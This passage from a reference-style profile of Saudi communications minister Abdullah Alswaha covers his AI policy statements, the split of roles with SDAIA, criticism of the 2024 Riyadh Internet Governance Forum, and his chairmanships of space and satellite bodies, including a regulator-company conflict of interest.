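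He has also avoided taking sides between the United States and China. At LEAP 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a strong and inexpensive model, he praised both DeepSeek and ChatGPT and said that "the world does not need polarization in the intelligent age". On his travels in 2026, he courted Chinese companies in July and American ones in September.

### The ministry and SDAIA

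Alswaha shares responsibility for AI with Abdullah Alghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which the king created as a separate body in 2019. SDAIA leads national AI strategy and governance. According to its 2019 report, the ministry is responsible for leading digital transformation, developing the communications and IT sector, extending broadband and attracting technology companies.

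Roughly, the ministry works on the networks, data centres, investors and workforce that AI needs, while SDAIA works on data and on how the country uses and governs AI. In a September 2026 agreement that fits this division, the ministry and Humain undertook to cooperate on AI infrastructure and look for investment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026).

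The division between the ministry and SDAIA is less clear abroad. The Geneva dialogue was about governance, which is SDAIA's field, but Alswaha headed the Saudi delegation and gave the speech. Okaz lists Alghamdi among those attending. Alswaha may have led because he is a minister. His speeches are only part of what the Saudi government says about AI risk, and SDAIA is the more likely source of detailed rules.

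### Safety and international rules

Alswaha has said little about the dangers of powerful AI. His reported speeches from 2024 to 2026 do not discuss humans losing control of AI systems, the use of AI to build weapons, or limits on training more capable models. When he talks about risk, he usually means exclusion, bias or error.

He has been more specific about international institutions. At the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, he said Saudi Arabia had presented seven recommendations. MCIT's *Communications Minister* (2024) lists four of them: an independent scientific committee on AI, a dialogue between governments, a platform for sharing standards, and a network to help countries build skills. These closely match the seven recommendations that the UN's advisory body on AI had published that month. That body had a Saudi member, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, so Saudi Arabia had a part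 in the recommendations, but they were not its alone. At least one had a result, since the dialogue Alswaha addressed in Geneva in 2026 was of the kind they proposed.

In December 2024 Riyadh hosted the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss how to run the internet. Saudi Arabia announced a "Riyadh Declaration" on AI at the opening. According to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI* (2024), the declaration promotes using AI to widen digital access, improve health and protect the environment. Alswaha added that the country was working to make algorithms fairer and more reliable, reduce errors that could harm people, and handle data safely, but he did not say how it would do this or who would check.

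In September 2026, Alswaha met Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, in New York. They discussed digital skills in developing countries and more inclusive digital government, according to Arab News' *Saudi communication minister meets UN official* (2026).

### The Riyadh forum and its critics

Amnesty International and other human rights groups criticised Saudi Arabia's hosting of the 2024 forum because its courts had imprisoned people for what they wrote online. In 2022 a court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison over posts on Twitter, though judges later shortened the sentence. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over posts and YouTube activity. After an appeal he received 30 years in prison instead.

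Critics also point to surveillance. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users who criticised the Saudi government.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman confirmed on Fox News in September 2023 that al-Ghamdi had been sentenced to death. He said that he was ashamed of the sentence, blamed laws that the government was trying to change, and said that he could not tell a judge to ignore the law. Al-Ghamdi received the 30-year sentence a year later.

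Although Alswaha's ministry does not run the courts or the security agencies, it promotes the services Saudis increasingly use to deal with the state. People may hesitate to use these services freely if a post can lead to prison. The ministry's account of the forum's opening is about access and inclusion and does not mention the prisoners.

At the August 2026 press conference, Alswaha said the government would soon announce a Freedom of Information Law. Laws with that name usually give citizens a right to request official documents. People Matters describes this one as supporting creativity and innovation while protecting "national sovereignty and confidential information". If the law defines those two exceptions broadly, officials could refuse many requests.

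## The Saudi Space Agency and other bodies Alswaha chairs or helps to direct

Alswaha has chaired Saudi Arabia's civil space body since May 2021. He also chairs the communications regulator, a digital government authority and a state-owned satellite company, and sits on the boards of several other companies and institutions.

### From commission to agency

King Salman created the Saudi Space Commission by royal decree on 27 December 2018 and put his son Prince Sultan bin Salman in charge, with cabinet rank. In 1985 the prince had become the first Arab and the first Muslim in space, on the American shuttle Discovery. Saudi Space Commission was the body's usual English name until 2023, though SpaceWatch.Global, a space industry news site, already called it an "agency" when it was new.

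Saudi Arabia already had satellites. King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology (KACST), the national research agency, had built two Earth observation satellites that China launched that same month. SpaceWatch.Global expected KACST to keep building satellites and managing missions, and the new body to set policy and handle cooperation with other countries.

The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that on 3 May 2021 the king made Prince Sultan a special adviser and appointed Alswaha chairman in his place. Alswaha had no known background in space. But he had chaired KACST since March, according to Arab News, so he now led the boards of both the policy body and the institution that built the satellites. He said at the time that space mattered for "a diversified and sustainable national economy", in line with Vision 2030.

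Two Saudi astronauts, Rayyanah Barnawi and Ali Al-Qarni, flew to the International Space Station on a mission from 21 to 31 May 2023 and carried out 14 experiments. Barnawi was the first Arab Muslim woman in space. In MCIT's *Supreme Space Council Vice President Congratulates Leadership* (2023), Alswaha credited the crown prince with supporting the astronaut programme and following "all the details". Saudi ministers routinely praise the leadership in this way, and the statement contains little information about what Alswaha himself did for the mission.

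Two weeks later, on 13 June, the cabinet turned the Commission into the Saudi Space Agency, according to Saudi Gazette's *Cabinet approves transformation of Saudi Space Commission into an agency* (2023). The agency's statute tasked it with developing space science and technology within the country, supporting their peaceful use, and applying the best international practice in satellites and exploration. Saudi Gazette's *Al-Swaha* (2023) reports that the change was also meant to help the agency carry out the national space strategy. A separate body, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which Alswaha also chairs, regulates commercial space services.

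### Chairing the board and running the agency

A chairman leads the board that sets policy and oversees managers, while a chief executive runs staff and programmes from day to day. Mohammed Al-Tamimi became the space body's acting chief executive in May 2021, the month Alswaha became its chairman. Al-Tamimi had also been governor of CST, its most senior executive, since October 2019. ITU's *H.E. Mohammed Al-Tamimi* calls him "the driving force" behind the national space strategy and credits him with reorganising the sector. Official biographies tend to be generous to their subjects, but this one is a reason not to credit Alswaha alone with the agency's work.

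According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia wins senior leadership role in key UN space body* (2026), the UN's outer-space committee elected Saudi Arabia its first vice-chair in June 2026, and the role went to Muryah Al-Shahrani, the Saudi Space Agency's general manager of space systems and infrastructure.

Alswaha's other public bodies have a similar division of roles. The orders of May 2021 made Ahmed Al Suwaiyan head of the Digital Government Authority, whose board Alswaha chairs. KACST's president, Munir El-Desouki, represented Saudi Arabia at an international meeting of research funders in 2026, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Elected Vice Chair of the Global Research Council*.

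By May 2023 Alswaha was also vice president of the Supreme Space Council, with the crown prince as president. The council, the agency and CST were the three parts of the reorganised space sector. The council presumably sits above the other two, since the crown prince leads it. If so, the vice presidency would give Alswaha a say in all national space policy and regular access to the crown prince, which chairing the agency alone might not. His official biography does not mention the position, so it is unclear whether he still holds it.

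### Posts at four dates

The table compares the chairmanships listed in two Arab News profiles from 2018 and 2021, Saudipedia's entry from October 2025, and the official biography on MCIT's website in March 2026. "No" means only that the source does not list the post.

| Body | What it does | Oct 2018 | May 2021 | Oct 2025 | Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST (formerly CITC) | Regulates communications, technology and space services | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
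| Saudi Post | Delivers mail and parcels | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| National Executive Digitization Committee | Sets strategy for digital projects across government | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| KACST | Conducts research and runs technology parks | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saudi Space Agency | Runs civil space programmes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Government Authority | Automates government services | No | No | Yes | Yes |
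| Research, Development and Innovation Authority (RDIA) | Funds and coordinates research | No | No | Yes | No |
| NEO Space Group | Sells satellite services | No | No | No | Yes |

The 2021 profile says that Alswaha "served" in three posts, which could mean that he had left them. An undated biography published by KAUST mentions RDIA, which the government created in 2021, and uses the space body's name from before June 2023, so it dates from between those years. It still lists his posts at the regulator and the digitization committee but not at Saudi Post, so he probably gave up the Saudi Post chair first.

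According to Saudi Gazette, Alswaha was already chairman of NEO Space Group in July 2024, but Saudipedia left out the post more than a year later. A post's absence from such a source is therefore weak evidence that he does not hold it.

### KACST and the research authority

It is unclear whether Alswaha still chairs KACST and RDIA. His earlier official biography listed both chairs, and the newer one lists neither. The ministry probably removed them on purpose when it updated the text, which suggests that he has left both. KACST dates from 1977 and works on energy, aerospace, biotechnology and other fields, according to the World Economic Forum's *King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology (KACST)*. RDIA proposes research policy, offers funding and coordinates research centres.

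There is a second clue for RDIA, but it is confusing. Saudipedia's *Research, Development, and Innovation Authority* (2025) names the prime minister, who is the crown prince, as chairman of the authority's board. The encyclopedia's entry on Alswaha, which has the same date, names Alswaha as chairman. One of the entries may be out of date. There is no second clue for KACST.

Press reports of the 2026 royal orders do not establish whether Alswaha has left KACST and RDIA. Neither Arab News' *Saudi Arabia issues royal decree appointing new ministers, governors* (2026), on the February orders, nor Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia Announces Series of Royal Appointments and Reshuffles* (2026), on the July orders, mentions a new chairman for either body. On 13 August the king re-formed the cabinet, as the law requires at least every four years, and kept all its members, so Alswaha remained minister. The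 National's *Saudi King reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026) reports that the king also replaced the chairmen of the procurement authority and the financial markets regulator that day, but mentions no change to Alswaha's posts. He has most likely left KACST and RDIA, but without an order or a current list of their board members, this remains an inference.

### Seats on other boards

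The official biography also gives Alswaha seats on five boards that he does not chair:

- **Humain** builds data centres and AI models. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 with the crown prince as chairman.
- **Alat** is a PIF company that manufactures electronics and industrial equipment.
- **NEOM** is the company developing the new city of that name. The crown prince chairs it too, according to Saudipedia's *Mohammed Bin Salman Bin Abdulaziz*.
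- **The Misk Foundation** is a non-profit organisation that the crown prince founded to support education and training for young people.
- **King Saud University** is a large public university in Riyadh.

These seats carry less authority than chairmanships, and ministers get some of them fairly routinely. King Saud University's board included five ministers in April 2026, along with the president of SDAIA and a representative of PIF. The Humain seat is closer to Alswaha's main work, since his ministry helps the company look for investment.

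The biography's list is incomplete. EXPRO's *Board Members* lists Alswaha on the board of the government's spending-efficiency authority, which the finance minister chairs. The listing is recent, because the same page names Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman as chairman of the procurement authority, a post he received only in August 2026. Saudipedia also lists Alswaha as a member of the Council of Economic and Development Affairs, a committee of ministers that oversees much of Vision 2030.

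### Satellite services: regulator, agency and company

Alswaha chairs the regulator of satellite services, the government's space agency and NEO Space Group, a state-owned company that sells satellite services. PIF (2024) announced NEO in May 2024 as a wholly owned company and a future "national champion", meaning a firm the state backs to lead an industry. Its board, chaired by Alswaha, appointed the telecoms executive Martijn Blanken as chief executive that July. Haithem Alfaraj succeeded him in April 2026, according to Satellite Markets' *Neo Space Group Appoints Haithem Alfaraj As New CEO* (2026).

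The company provides in-flight internet for Riyadh Air, Thai Airways and Turkish Airlines. It has bought other businesses, including UP42, and opened an online marketplace for geospatial data, such as satellite images. It also obtained CST's approval for its Earth observation platform, according to Capacity's *Neo Space Group appoints Haithem Alfaraj*. Alswaha was therefore chairman of both the company and the regulator whose permission it needed. The article does not report whether CST's board took part in the decision, and it gives no sign that CST treated the company leniently.

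CST's board has 11 members. CST's *Our Board Members* lists Alswaha as chairman and Haytham Al-Ohali, the acting governor, as vice chairman. The communications ministry has another representative. The finance, commerce and investment ministries, KACST and the Presidency of State Security have one each, and the other three members come from the private sector. The board's decisions are therefore not Alswaha's alone, but as chairman he has more influence than an ordinary member, and another member represents his ministry.

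The argument for a shared chairman is that he can coordinate these bodies. A satellite business needs radio frequencies, licences, ground stations, trained engineers and early customers. In Saudi Arabia the state supplies or controls much of this, and a delay at one body can hold up the others. If the agency plans a programme that needs new rules, a shared chairman can make sure CST starts work on them in time. He can also stop the agency from building something that the company already sells. This matters more in a young industry with few specialists. CST valued the Saudi space economy at $8.7 billion in 2024 and projects $31.6 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 12% a year, according to figures in Arab News' *Saudi space economy set to nearly quadruple to $31.6bn by 2035* (2026).

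The case against this arrangement is that a regulator should be independent of the firms it regulates. A foreign company that wants to compete with NEO Space Group in selling satellite images in Saudi Arabia must ask CST for approval and may have to hand over technical and commercial plans. CST's chairman is also responsible for NEO's success. Even if CST handles the application fairly, the foreign company can't easily know this and may decide to invest elsewhere. Saudi customers could then have less choice and face higher prices.

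CST's own duties add to the difficulty. In December 2024 the cabinet amended the commission's statute. In CST's *Al-Swaha and Al-Tamimi express their gratitude to the leadership*, Alswaha said the new version would help the communications, technology and space markets grow and attract investment. Al-Tamimi, then the governor, said it would also strengthen market regulation and raise standards. Officials who must also make the sector grow may find it hard to rule against the company the state has chosen to lead it, although many regulators have a duty to encourage investment, and good rules can do that.

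Coordination is a good reason for the minister to chair the space agency, which carries out government policy, and perhaps a reason to involve him in CST's long-term plans. It is a much weaker reason for him to chair NEO Space Group as well, because the Supreme Space Council can already coordinate the government's plans, and the company could send a representative when it needs to. Alswaha could also keep all three chairs and withdraw from any CST decision that affects the company. CST's list of board members does not mention a rule requiring him to withdraw, but such a list would not normally include one.

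Giving the company a different chairman would remove the most direct conflict, but not the state's interest in the outcome. PIF owns NEO Space Group, and the crown prince chairs PIF (PIF, 2026). He is also prime minister and president of the Supreme Space Council. Alswaha would therefore still be regulating a business owned by a fund led by the head of his own government.
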